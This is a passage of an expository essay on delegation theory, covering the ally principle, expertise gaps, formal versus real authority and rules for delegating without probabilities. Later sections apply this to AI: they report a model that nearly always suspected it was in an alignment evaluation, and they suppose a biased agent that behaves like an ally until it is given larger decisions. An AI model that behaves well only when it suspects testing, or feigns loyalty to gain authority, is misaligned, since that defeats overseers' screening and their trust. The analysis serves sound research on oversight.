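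Software is much worse at finding constraints than at finding delegations. Vannoni and colleagues tested their method on more than 150 European Community laws that another researcher had coded by hand. The software's counts accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the hand counts of delegations, but only 6 percent for constraints. Vannoni and colleagues suspect that the hand coding of constraints was subjective. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, say that the few existing measures do not easily capture both delegations and constraints consistently over time. They propose using agencies' budgets instead, adjusted for the spending limits that Congress attaches. Any discretion index must measure both delegations and constraints, so a finding about delegation alone may not hold for discretion.

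### From these laws to an extreme gap

The evidence supports the direction of the trade-off reasonably well. Legislatures tend to delegate more on complex subjects and less to officials they have reason to distrust, and researchers using quite different methods have found at least part of this pattern. Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that opposes broad delegation, examined the statutes behind major federal regulations from two years to show that Congress can write detailed laws and often has. But it concedes that Congress leaves some technical questions to experts and rarely sets standards that require technical fact-finding, such as a maximum concentration of lead in drinking water.

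The size of the effect is much harder to estimate outside the range of these laws. Extending Epstein and O'Halloran's regression linearly would imply that Congress gives up all control over a subject once its committee holds roughly 900 hearings per Congress, about seven times the highest number in their data. Nobody proposes this, but the data don't show where the relationship would stop being linear.

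The regressions also do not show whether conflict grows with complexity. In the model, that relationship determines whether a more ignorant principal should delegate more. Epstein and O'Halloran measure conflict by party control, which is the same for every law passed under the same Congress and president. Their measure would therefore not change if legislators and officials disagreed more sharply about obscure subjects than familiar ones.

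Enacted laws are also a selective record. If Congress found a subject too difficult to legislate on and too dangerous to delegate, it might pass nothing, and the subject would not appear among the 257 laws. Because laws show only what legislators chose, even a perfect correlation between complexity and discretion would not prove that delegating served legislators well.

Legislators could question the officials in these studies and, with help from their staff, usually understand them. None of the studies includes an agent whose reasoning legislators could not understand however many hearings they held. The results therefore cannot show whether a legislature would give such an agent almost unlimited discretion, as the formula for *d*\* implies when bias stays fixed, or refuse to delegate to it at all.

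## The ally principle and where it fails

So far the principal could only widen or narrow a given agent's discretion, but often it can also choose the agent. Presidents nominate agency heads, ministers pick advisers, and a legislature can assign a new programme to one department or another. The usual advice, known as the ally principle, is to delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to the principal's own, other things equal. According to Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, theories of delegation in public law universally assume this principle, even when the principal is a higher court and the agent a lower one.

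### Why closer is usually better

In the spatial model, if a fully informed agent has full discretion, the principal's loss is *b*², where *b* is the agent's bias, so the principal always does better with the less biased agent.

The principal still prefers the less biased agent when it can cap policy. Suppose it chooses the best cap for a strongly biased agent, then applies the same cap to a mildly biased one. If the shock is low enough that the cap binds both agents, they produce the same outcome. Otherwise the milder agent's outcome is closer to 0. The principal is therefore better off with the milder agent, and can do better still by adjusting the cap. The formula for the loss under the best cap, *b*² − (2/3)*b*³/*R*, gives the same ranking, since the loss rises with *b* at the rate 2*b*(1 − *b*/*R*), which is positive for every bias between 0 and *R*.

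Scholars also use "ally principle" for a different claim, that a principal gives more discretion to a closer agent. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) point out in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that both claims hold in the standard model, where the best limit is *R* − *b*. In other models, one can hold without the other. Jo describes a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which agencies carry out policy badly. The legislature gives a distant agency more discretion than a close one but would still prefer the close one. The discretion claim can also fail when the agent holds a veto. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) cites a model in which a proposer offers a menu of options to someone who can always keep the status quo. More sympathetic vetoers tend to get smaller menus, presumably because the proposer needs fewer concessions to win their consent.

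Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on risk aversion. Many depend instead on an assumption that modellers had ignored, that the uncertainty is the same whichever policy anyone chooses. The ally principle does not need risk aversion when agents are fully informed. Each agent would produce one certain outcome, so any principal whose losses grow with distance from its ideal policy picks the agent whose outcome is nearer. If policy has several dimensions, the principal has to measure distance by its own losses, so a minister who cares mainly about cost should prefer an adviser who agrees with her about cost, even if they disagree about much else.

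The principle becomes less secure when agents are not fully informed. Anesi and Seidmann describe how Bendor and Meirowitz represent competence: an agent learns the shock with probability *q* and otherwise knows no more than the principal. An agent that has not learned the shock sets *p* = *b*, and the principal then loses *b*² + σ² on average. The overall expected loss is

*b*² + (1 − *q*)σ²

If two agents have the same *q*, the principal still does better with the ally. But if σ² is 33.3, as in the example with *R* = 10, the principal's expected loss is 17.7 with an ally that has *b* = 1 and learns the shock half the time, compared with 9 for a fully informed agent with *b* = 3.

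### Choosing a more distant agent

Gersen and Vermeule propose an "enemy principle" for cases in which a rational principal delegates to agents who do not share its preferences, or whose preferences are uncertain at the time. The framers of a constitution delegate under this uncertainty whenever they give powers to an office that their opponents may one day hold. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explores one of several reasons to choose an agent with different preferences, which is that the agent's bias may lead it to learn more.

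The best-known reason to appoint an agent with different preferences is to make a promise credible. A government would like low inflation, but it is tempted to let prices rise faster than people expect, because surprise inflation temporarily raises employment. People foresee this and set wages accordingly, so the government ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. The standard remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. It comes from a 1985 article by the economist Kenneth Rogoff, which Bendor, Glazer and Hammond (2000) cite in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science*.

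Suppose employment exceeds its normal level by as much as inflation exceeds expectations. The government loses the square of inflation plus the square of employment's distance from a target 4 points above normal. If the government sets inflation itself, people expect 4 percent and get it, because at any lower expected rate the government would gain by surprising them. Its loss is 32. A banker who counts inflation four times as heavily settles at 1 percent, and the government's loss, by its own measure, falls to 17. The price is that this banker does less to steady employment, letting through four-fifths of any unexpected shock where the government would let through half. In this example, though, the government would need shocks with a standard deviation above about 9 points before it preferred a banker who shared its priorities. The arrangement also requires that the government cannot overrule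 the banker once people have set their wages. (Scholars often call an agent with this kind of independence a trustee.)

An appointment can also affect how a rival behaves. Suppose a country wants an outcome of 0, its negotiating partner wants 10, and talks always end halfway between the two negotiators' positions. An envoy who wants 0 gets an outcome of 5, and a hardliner who wants −10 gets 0. But if the partner responds by appointing a hardliner who wants 20, the talks end at 5 again.

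Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024), in *Embracing the Enemy*, study two parties that compete repeatedly to set policy. A centrist party can improve either one's chances of leading but cannot shut the other out for good. If the two competed only once, the centrist would back its friend, the party closer to it. Over many rounds, the centrist's best plan is to back its friend only until the other party, its enemy, first gains power. From then on, it supports the enemy in exchange for moderate policies.

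The centrist can gain substantially by backing its enemy instead of its friend. Suppose the centrist shares its friend's ideal policy of 0, the enemy wants 1, and the centrist's backing raises a party's chance of leading from 50 to 70 percent. Each round counts for 90 percent of the one before, and holding office is worth half as much to a party as moving policy from one end of the line to the other. If the centrist keeps backing its friend, the enemy leads 30 percent of the time and sets policy at 1, so policy is on average 0.30 away from what the centrist wants. If the centrist switches, the equations imply that the enemy leads 70 percent of the time but sets policy at about 0.26, which reduces the average distance to 0.18. This assumes that the centrist can commit to keep supporting a party it dislikes. Delgado-Vega and Schneider illustrate the pattern with Weimar Germany, where established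 parties first shunned the nationalist DNVP and later worked with it. The DNVP went on to join Hitler's first cabinet, so the example gives little reason to expect such moderation to last.

### Agencies with staff, and agents who know less

The law review essay *Subdelegating Powers* points out that lower-level officials and tenured staff, who are better informed than the agency's head but may be biased, often exercise the powers that statutes give to the agency. In Jo's model of this, a subordinate sets a policy first, and the boss either accepts it or replaces it at some loss to himself. The boss will tolerate a policy close enough to what he wants, so a subordinate with different aims chooses the policy he likes best among those the boss will accept.

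Suppose the legislature wants 0, the career staff want −5, and the boss will tolerate anything within 3 of his own position. A boss who shares the legislature's position of 0 will accept −3, while a boss at 3 will accept 0, which is what the legislature wanted. Jo uses the term "overshooting effect" for the legislature offsetting the staff's bias by appointing someone who leans the other way.

The effect disappears if replacing a policy is hard enough. If the boss would tolerate any policy within 10 of his position, the staff get a policy of −5 whether he stands at 0 or at 3. Jo finds the same when the difficulty of changing a policy rises steeply with the distance the boss moves it. The staff can then propose a policy so extreme that his partial correction moves it to where they wanted it. Either way, the legislature should look for allies among the staff, because the boss's views make no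 difference. A boss who cannot draft an alternative to his experts' proposal is probably in this position, and a wider expertise gap between boss and staff would make the problem more common.

Jo's model may also help explain why tests based on divided government reach different results. Jo cites studies that support the ally principle, but also Craig Volden's work on state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996, which found no association between delegation and divided government. The president's distance from Congress may differ from the distance between Congress and what an agency will do.

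Anesi and Seidmann find a different complication when the world can be in only a few possible states. In one of their examples, a jury may be too keen to reach some verdict. Jurors who are unsure about murder might compromise on manslaughter, so judges tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

Suppose the principal's ideal policy is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the agent, who knows which, always wants 1.2 more. The best menu contains three policies: 0.6, 1.8 and 2.6. The gaps between them stop the agent from exceeding the principal's ideal by the full 1.2, and the principal's average loss is 0.38. If the bias rises to 1.3, the best menu becomes 0.65, 1.95 and 2.65. Every permitted policy is higher, but the agent has as many choices as before, so the claim about discretion fails. The principal would still rather appoint the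 less biased agent.

The principal may even prefer an agent who knows less. Suppose an amateur has the same bias of 1.2 but cannot tell whether the principal's ideal is 0 or 1. The principal can limit this agent to two policies, 0.8 and 2.6. When the ideal is 0 or 1, the amateur wants 1.7 on average, which is equally far from both policies, so it is willing to take 0.8. The principal's average loss falls to 0.30. An expert offered the same menu would know when the ideal was 1 and would then take 2.6.

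Anesi and Seidmann prove that, with at least four equally likely states and a bias in the middle range, some amateur always beats the expert. But an amateur who could not tell any of the four states apart would leave the principal with a loss of 1.25, the same as having no agent. To choose the right amateur, the principal would need to know exactly which facts an agent confuses, which is hard for a principal that lacks the expertise itself.

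### Skill against loyalty

A wide expertise gap undermines the ally principle more directly, because the most capable agent may not be an ally. If each candidate misjudges the shock by an error that averages zero and the principal delegates fully, the principal's expected loss is the square of the chosen agent's bias plus the variance of that agent's error.

| Agent | Bias | Error variance | Expected loss |
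|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Expert stranger, bias known | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Expert stranger, bias unknown | Mean 0, standard deviation 6 | 0 | 36 |

A principal that knows the stranger's bias should choose the stranger if that bias is below about 5.1, the square root of 26. If the principal does not know the bias, its expected loss from choosing the stranger is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, so the expected loss can be large even when the average bias is zero. If the unknown bias follows a normal distribution, there is a 60 percent chance that the stranger will do better than the ally. The ally is still the better choice on average, because in the other 40 percent of cases the principal's loss from choosing the stranger averages 79.

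Limits on discretion could reverse this result. If the bias is evenly distributed and the principal knows as little about it as about the shock, the cap and floor that Laussel and Long recommend reduce the loss by 42 percent. That would cut the stranger's loss from 36 to about 21, which is less than the ally's.

When the subject becomes much harder, the better choice between the ally and the stranger depends on which kind of uncertainty grows. If the ally's error variance rises to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the stranger is better by a wide margin, even with an unknown bias. But the ally is better again if the principal becomes so unsure of the stranger's aims that the standard deviation of the bias exceeds 100. An agent far beyond its principals' understanding might well increase both kinds of uncertainty, since a principal who cannot follow the agent's reasoning also has less evidence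 about what the agent wants.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse the same exchange for AI systems. They first ask when a principal would let an agent make any decision, whatever it concerns. If the two share the same values, the principal must have "total trust" in the agent. This means that, for every quantity and every threshold *t*, a principal who learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least *t* must also expect it to be at least *t*. Suppose a legislature expects only 90 cases of a disease even after learning that its health agency expects at least 100. It would not want the agency to decide on a programme that breaks even at 100 cases, because the agency would launch the programme when the legislature expected it to lose money.

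If values may differ as well, universal delegation requires that the principal would agree with the agent's ranking of every pair of options once it learned the agent's beliefs and aims. In the spatial model, any bias violates this condition. For example, an agent with *b* = 4 would choose a guaranteed outcome of 4 over a guaranteed outcome of 0, although the principal prefers 0.

Delegating one kind of decision is less demanding, because the agent's knowledge can make up for its bias, though it does not always do so. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob first learns one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would raise her average payoff to about 2.33. But Bob values every payoff at either 4 more or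 3 less than Alice does, and she does not know which. If he decides, her average payoff is about 1.92. She should therefore keep the decision, because his misalignment lowers her average payoff by 0.42, which is more than the 0.33 his information could add.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options and problems that become available once it is in charge. This accounts for the principal's ignorance of what the agent could do, which the sum of squared bias and error variance leaves out. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two better ones. They have identical beliefs and aims, but if each box is equally likely to come up, delegating to Bob raises her average payoff from 0.67 to 1.9. Reach can make a hostile agent worth hiring if the worst of its options is better for the principal than the best of the principal's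 own. It can also make a mildly biased agent dangerous by adding options such as sophisticated manipulation. The framework can handle either case, but the principal has to supply the probabilities, including how likely the agent is to find options the principal has never thought of.

### Telling an ally from a stranger

A principal can apply the ally principle only if it can tell who is an ally. In the example with an unknown bias, if a test revealed the stranger's bias exactly, the principal could hire the stranger when the bias was below 5.1 and the ally otherwise. Its expected loss would fall from 26 to about 15.

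A weaker test may be worthless. Suppose it never fails a stranger who would be better than the ally, but catches only some of those who would be worse. Relying on it beats hiring the ally only if it catches at least 48 percent of the worse strangers. If it passes every stranger, a principal that trusts it hires them all and loses 36, 10 more than without the test.

Poor screening also harms well-motivated agents. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, argue that voters who cannot distinguish well-motivated executives from badly motivated ones withhold authority they would prefer to grant, which leaves everyone worse off. They suggest ways for a well-motivated executive to signal its motives, including independent commissions within the executive branch. Such a signal is informative only if a badly motivated executive would lose more by sending it than a well-motivated one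 would. A capable agent can easily give the right answers to a questionnaire, whatever its motives.

AI developers and governments screen advanced systems with alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend, but some systems suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When a system suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it believes that its actions have real consequences. A perfectly loyal system could have the same suspicion, so the finding does not show that the model was misaligned. If more capable systems are also better at recognising tests, screening will become less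 reliable as the expertise gap widens.

A principal could instead delegate small decisions repeatedly and judge the agent by the results. Herrmann and colleagues report simulations in which a standard learning algorithm, choosing each time whether to delegate, converged on the best policy. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. This approach also assumes that the agent behaves the same way throughout, but a biased agent that expected larger decisions later would have good reason to act like an ally until it got them.

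## Expertise that the principal cannot reconstruct

A principal who watches an agent make decisions also learns about the subject. In the model *x* = *p* + *w*, where the outcome *x* is the policy *p* plus a shock *w*, seeing one policy and its outcome is enough to predict the outcome of any other policy. *Mimicking and Modifying* (Glick and Myers 2012) gives the example of a governor who wants to raise Medicaid coverage in her state by 10 percent. A neighbouring state increases spending by 5 percent, and its coverage rises by 7 percent. If the same shock applies to every policy, the shock must be +2, so she can increase spending by 8 percent and be certain that coverage will rise by 10 percent.

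A legislature that knows its agency's bias can infer *w* from one honest recommendation, without waiting for a result, and no longer needs the agency after that.

Glick and Myers point out that the next people to gain Medicaid coverage might be young adults who are cheap to insure, or people who are hard to reach without expensive advertising. The neighbour's result is therefore a good guide to the effect of a 6 percent increase, but not of a 30 percent one.

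### A random path from policies to outcomes

In *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, Callander replaces the single shock with a random path. Imagine moving along the line of policies in tiny steps. Each step changes the outcome by a small average amount plus a random amount that is independent of all the others. Mathematicians call such a path Brownian motion. Let *m* be the average slope of the path and *s*² its variability, meaning the variance that each unit of policy change adds. If the old policy has a known outcome *y*, then a policy at a distance *d* along the line has

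expected outcome *y* + *md*, with variance *s*²*d*

The expert knows the whole path, while the principal knows only *m*, *s*² and the outcome of the old policy. The principal can therefore predict the effects of small changes fairly well but those of large changes badly. The path can also reverse direction, so a stricter emissions rule might leave the air dirtier. Seeing one more result reveals one more point on the path but leaves the rest uncertain.

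Callander measures the complexity of an issue by the ratio *s*²/|*m*|. If *s*² is zero, the path is a straight line, and the principal can infer the result of every policy from one known result, as in the simple model. The higher the ratio, the less the principal can learn about other policies from the one its agent chose.

### When an uninformed principal leaves a policy alone

Suppose the principal wants an outcome of 0, a known policy gives an outcome *y* above 0, and *m* is negative, so moving further along the line lowers the outcome on average. If the principal moves a distance *d* beyond the known policy, its expected loss is

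(*y* − |*m*|*d*)² + *s*²*d*

At the start of the move, the first term falls at the rate 2|*m*|*y* and the second rises at the rate *s*². The benefit of each further step shrinks as the expected outcome approaches 0, while the added risk per step stays the same. So if the first small step is not worthwhile, no larger move is either. The principal therefore leaves the policy alone when

*y* ≤ *s*²/(2|*m*|)

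With *m* = −1 and *s*² = 4, the threshold is 2. A principal with a known outcome of 1.5 loses 2.25 by staying put. Moving half a unit would raise its expected loss to 3. Moving 1.5 units would bring the expected outcome to 0, but the added variance would raise the expected loss to 6. If the known outcome is 10, the principal should move only 8 units, to where the expected outcome is 2. This lowers its expected loss from 100 to 36.

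The old policy still gives 10, but the principal now has an expert who wants an outcome of 1.5. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study an expert who recommends the first policy, counting outwards from the old one, that achieves what the expert wants. The principal knows the expert's bias, so it knows that this policy will give 1.5. Every policy between the old one and the recommended one gives a worse outcome, because the path has no jumps and first reaches 1.5 at the recommendation. Beyond the recommendation, the principal knows only the average slope and the variability, and by the calculation above it does best to stay put. It therefore follows the recommendation unchanged. It would prefer 0, and it knows that some policy further along gives 0, but it does not know which one. In the simple model, it would have moved policy by 1.5 and got exactly what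 it wanted.

The principal's loss is 2.25, the same as if it had delegated the decision entirely. In the simple model, advice was much worse than delegation because the adviser had to be vague to be believed. Here the expert can be precise, because a precise recommendation does not give the principal enough information to improve on it. The principal also need not commit to leaving the expert's choice in place. Callander concludes that only sufficiently complex issues can be delegated, since on simpler ones the legislature would overrule its agent. Congress does tend to delegate more on complex subjects, but this fits the older explanation equally well, in which an ignorant legislature has more to gain from expertise. The studies of enacted laws cannot separate the two explanations.

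The result holds only if the expert's ideal is close enough to the principal's. If the expert wanted 3, the principal would move one unit past the recommendation and reduce its expected loss from 9 to 8. An expert who foresaw this would distort the recommendation, and precise advice would break down. The principal must also dislike risk. If its loss rose only in proportion to distance from its ideal, it would always move at least slightly past the recommendation.

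The expert's aim must also lie between the principal's ideal and the old outcome. If the old policy had produced −3, the path from there to the expert's aim of 1.5 would pass through the principal's ideal of 0, so the principal would have reason to move policy part of the way back.

### What makes an expert harder to overrule

The threshold rises in proportion to complexity. If *s*² is 20 instead of 4, the principal will follow an expert whose preferred outcome is anything up to 10, as long as the old policy is worse.

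Aybas and Callander show that if the range of possible policies is narrow enough, the principal follows even an expert whose bias exceeds the threshold. In a narrow range, the path may never fall to the outcome the expert prefers. The expert then recommends the policy with the lowest available outcome, which is also the best one for the principal. The principal cannot tell whether this has happened, but if it has, any change to the policy would worsen the outcome, and the first small change would worsen it especially fast. This risk can outweigh the possible gain from adjusting a recommendation that suits only the expert.

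The expert's position is even stronger if knowledge is purely local, so that outcomes tend to drift back towards the old outcome of 10 as policy moves away from anything known. The principal then expects any departure from the recommendation to undo the improvement, so it will follow an expert whose preferred outcome is anywhere between 0 and 10. It would follow an expert who wanted 9.9, even though its loss would fall only from 100 to about 98.

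An expert can hold this power without knowing vastly more than the principal. In another of Aybas and Callander's examples, policies are separate options, and the principal knows that its ideal is either one or two steps beyond the recommendation. A wrong guess between the two misses the ideal by a hundred times as much as the recommendation does, and so does every option other than these three. If the two possibilities are equally likely, guessing multiplies the principal's expected loss by 5,000. By contrast, a principal in the simple model that does not know whether its adviser is biased can correct for part of the suspected bias. Experts are therefore hardest to overrule where partial corrections are dangerous.

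Experts can gain influence by explaining more. Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2021), in *The Power of Referential Advice*, study experts who can recommend a policy and also disclose verifiable facts about the alternatives. A well-chosen disclosure makes the other options less attractive and the recommendation more persuasive. A legislature that required its agency to discuss alternatives, but let the agency choose which facts to report, might become more dependent on it.

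The principal could try to learn by experiment instead. In *Searching for Good Policies*, Callander (2008) models voters who try one policy after another and care only about the current period. With the same *m* and *s*² and an outcome of 5 under the old policy, they first move policy by 3 units, expecting an outcome of 2. If the result is worse than 7.25, they return to the old policy and stay there, although they know a better one exists. In Callander's simulations, voters starting from 5 changed policy about two and a half times on average before settling. Patient voters would experiment more, but bad results can still make them give up.

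Experience helps a principal much more when it includes outcomes on both sides of the principal's ideal, so one past policy that went too far can be more useful than several that did not go far enough. Suppose the expert recommends a policy with an outcome of 1.5, and the principal already knows that a policy one unit further along has an outcome of −1.5. A policy halfway between the two has an expected outcome of 0 and a variance of only 1, because knowing both ends narrows the range of likely outcomes between them. The principal can therefore cut its expected loss from 2.25 to 1 by overruling the expert and choosing the halfway policy.

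All these results assume that the principal calculates correctly. Glick and Myers tested this with 67 people, who each played 100 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a computer player's number and the result it produced, then chose their own number, aiming for a result close to zero. The further they moved from the computer's number, the more variable their result became. Participants learned slowly. The published version, *Learning from others* (2015), reports that they adjusted to the uncertainty but departed from the best strategy in important ways, particularly in more complex situations. The prediction that principals will follow biased experts is therefore least secure in complex situations, where the model makes it most strongly.

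### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 article, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In the example with an expert who wants 1.5, the principal keeps formal authority throughout. It can reject any recommendation and choose any policy, yet the outcome is exactly what the expert wants.

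Aybas and Callander point out that Aghion and Tirole assumed the merits of different projects were independent, so learning about one revealed nothing about the others. When policy outcomes follow a random path, how much one policy reveals about another can vary, and so can the expert's power. As complexity rises, experts with larger biases gain real authority. Formal authority still has some value because the principal can always keep the old policy, so an expert whose aims it knows cannot leave it worse off than before.

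In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction to organisations that use commercial AI systems for advice. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers formally approve every decision. The company that sells the system has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty, which is known as alignment, and customers cannot change that training. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for this arrangement, in which a manager delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside company has set.

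Park tested four language models on 20 business decisions, each with two options, and changed the circumstances to see whether the models would change their recommendations. A version of Meta's Llama was much less able to switch after alignment training than before. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least comparably rigid. When Park asked the models to rank the interests of different groups, alignment training changed the order.

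These experiments measured what the systems recommended, not whether managers followed the advice. A rigid adviser is not necessarily powerful, because a manager who knows that a system always leans towards caution can allow for it when the alternatives are familiar. If the manager cannot predict what the alternatives would do, however, she has a reason in Callander's model to follow the advice anyway.

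In simple settings, rules that limit a legislature's freedom to amend an expert committee's proposals can encourage the committee to acquire and use expertise. Aybas and Callander suggest that in complex settings, principals would instead want institutions that weaken the expert's control.

### Delegating without probabilities

Even the uninformed principal in Callander's model knows the average slope of the path and how variable it is. A principal facing a new technology may have no basis for estimating either. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the simple model and examines what a principal should do if it cannot say how likely any shock is.

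Suppose a legislature is deciding how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount lies somewhere between 0 and 20 million, and only the agency knows where. The agency always wants to spend 10 million more than the right amount. The legislature's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and the right amount. This loss is what He and colleagues call regret, because a fully informed legislature would have avoided it. The legislature looks for the rule that minimizes its largest expected regret across all possible right amounts.

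The legislature cannot get its worst-case loss below 100 with any fixed menu of permitted amounts. The worst-case loss is 100 if it gives the agency full discretion. It is also 100 if the legislature ignores the agency and spends 10 million, because the right amount might be 0 or 20 million. A cap does no better, because if a menu leaves the agency any useful choice, there is some case in which the agency gets exactly what it wants, or something even further from what the legislature wants.

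The legislature can do better by choosing the agency's spending rule at random before the agency acts. With probability one-third it fixes spending at 5 million, and with probability two-thirds it lets the agency choose any amount from 10 million to 20 million.

| Right amount | Loss if fixed at 5 | Loss if agency chooses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
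| 20 | 225 | 0 | 75 |

The fixed amount does badly when a lot of spending is needed, and discretion does badly when little is needed. Mixing them reduces the worst expected loss to 75.

The best rule brings it down to about 67. This rule always allows a default of about 8.2 million, never allows anything between 8.2 and 11.8 million, and sometimes also allows a range of larger amounts, with a randomly drawn floor and ceiling. An agency that sees no need for flood defences still wants to spend 10 million, so it would choose 9 if it could. The gap rules that out, and since 8.2 and 11.8 are equally far from 10, the agency is willing to take the default. The floor determines how strong the case for spending must be before the agency prefers the higher range, and the ceiling limits how much it can then spend.

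He and colleagues show that the principal can run this as an approval procedure. The principal announces the floor, and the agent either accepts the default or applies for more. The principal then approves or rejects the application by lottery, and an approved agent chooses freely within the range. They illustrate the default and the gap with a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer but will consider a much higher one for an exceptional candidate.

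When the bias is small relative to the range of possibilities, the best rule barely improves on full discretion. If the agency wanted only 2 million too much, the legislature's worst-case loss would be 4 under full discretion and about 3.9995 under the best rule. A principal that has no probabilities to work with can even be more willing to delegate. If it must choose between full discretion and none, it grants full discretion up to a bias of 10 million, compared with about 5.8 million if it thought every amount equally likely to be right. This is because deciding without the agency looks worse when the principal judges it by its worst case instead of its average.

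The principal still needs to know every action the agent could take and the full range of possible right amounts, since the guarantee does not cover cases outside that range. As in any version of the simple model, it must also be able to commit to leaving the agent's choice in place. He and colleagues do not combine unknown probabilities with expertise that the principal cannot reconstruct.

The same rule is still best if the principal knows only the direction and maximum size of the agent's bias, even if the bias varies with the circumstances in some unknown way. But the principal does need to know that maximum. If the agency might want 20 million more than the right amount, the best rule is to spend 10 million and ignore the agency.

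## How agents acquire expertise and how principals lose it

In the models so far, the agent starts out knowing more than the principal. Real officials have to learn their subject, and much of what they learn, such as how an agency keeps its records, is worth little to any other employer. An official who spends years learning it takes a risk, because the government may later dismiss him or use his work for policies he dislikes. Much of the literature therefore treats discretion as the reward that makes this effort worthwhile.

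### Slackers and zealots

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model a legislature and an official over two periods. Some officials are zealots, who care about policy outcomes, and the rest are slackers, who care only about material rewards. Each official knows his own type, but the legislature does not. As in the spatial model, a random shock separates policy from outcome, and the legislature limits how far policy may move. Play runs in this order:

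1. The legislature sets the official's discretion.
2. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert. Only an expert learns the shock.
3. The official sets policy within the limits.
4. The official either leaves for a better-paid job or tries to stay. If he tries to stay, he keeps his post with a probability that represents the security of his tenure.
5. The legislature sets discretion for the second period, knowing whether the official is an expert. If he has gone, a new recruit takes his place.

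Slackers do not care about policy, so they always leave for the outside job, which pays more. They also never learn the subject, because the knowledge would not raise their pay. Zealots may accept lower pay in return for influence over policy.

The legislature gives no discretion to an official it knows to be uninformed, because he would only use it to move policy toward his own preferences. It gives a proven expert the most discretion, and a newcomer, who may be a slacker, generally gets something in between. The legislature does not have to promise this in advance, because once an official has become an expert, giving him discretion is in its own interest.

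Suppose becoming an expert costs a zealot 10, and having an informed official in charge instead of an uninformed one is worth 8 to him in each of two periods. He would not learn for the benefit of one period alone. Suppose also that the outside job pays 2 more, that a quarter of recruits are zealots and, for simplicity, that experts and newcomers have the same discretion. If the zealot leaves after the first period, there is a one-in-four chance that his replacement will become an expert anyway, so staying is worth 6 to him on average, or 4 after the lost pay. His total gain from learning is therefore 8 plus 4 times his chance of keeping the post, and he will learn only if that chance is at least one half.

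Tenure encourages learning only if officials also have discretion. An official who has to carry out a fixed policy has no use for knowing the shock, so the gain of 8 from knowing it would fall to zero. Learning is also more likely if zealots are fairly rare. If three-quarters of recruits were zealots, each zealot would prefer to leave the work to the next one. Staying would be worth only 2, which the lost pay would cancel, so nobody would learn.

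The model has two possible outcomes. In one, officials are short-term clerks with no special knowledge or discretion. In the other, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", zealots become experts and try to make a career of public service. The reformers who designed the American civil service hoped for neutral experts who would carry out any elected government's wishes, but in the model, officials who would do that have no reason to become experts. A legislature that wants expertise therefore has to accept agents with strong views. If those views are too far from its own, it does better with clerks.

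This conclusion depends on the assumption that bureaucrats receive no bonuses for expertise. Gailmard and Patty point out that the US civil service had only recently introduced explicit financial incentives, and that bonuses would not work if the legislature could not observe who had acquired expertise. If the legislature could observe expertise and pay for it, slackers would acquire it too, and neutral experts would be possible.

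### Getting an agent to investigate

An agency with general expertise still has to investigate particular proposals, such as a ban on asbestos. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, considers an overseer, such as a court or legislature, that can make regulating more burdensome for an agency, for example by requiring a longer record of evidence. Information is useful to the agency only if it could change the decision, so the agency investigates most when it would otherwise be undecided.

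Suppose an agency thinks a ban is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 6 units of harm. With no procedural burden, an uninformed agency would impose the ban and gain 2 units on average. An informed agency would impose it only in the good case and gain 5 on average, so the information is worth 3. If imposing the ban carries a procedural burden of 2 units, an uninformed agency is indifferent between imposing it and doing nothing, and the information is worth 4. If the burden is 6, an uninformed agency would do nothing, and the information is worth only 2. Extra procedure therefore makes an agency better informed, up to a point, if it would otherwise impose the ban without information, but worse informed if it would otherwise do nothing.

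The overseer usually wants more research than the agency does, because the agency bears most of the cost. The overseer may therefore impose a burden on an eager agency even when it fully shares the agency's policy views. In Stephenson's model, the overseer can commit in advance to imposing the burden and to letting the agency's decision stand.

A principal can also get more investigation by choosing an agent who is less sure than the principal about what to do. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Suppose the president is 90 percent sure which policy is right. A minister who was equally sure would see little point in investigating. A minister who thought the odds were even would investigate more, but would worry too much, by the president's standards, about the less likely case. The best minister is 75 percent sure. In general, the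 minister's odds should be the square root of the president's, here 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, however much effort investigating takes.

A minister with the president's beliefs but suitably different preferences would do equally well. This is a limited exception to the ally principle. If the president were 70 percent sure that a policy was right, a minister who thought it only 20 percent likely to be right might investigate and still serve her worse than one who learned nothing.

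### When someone else has paid for the knowledge

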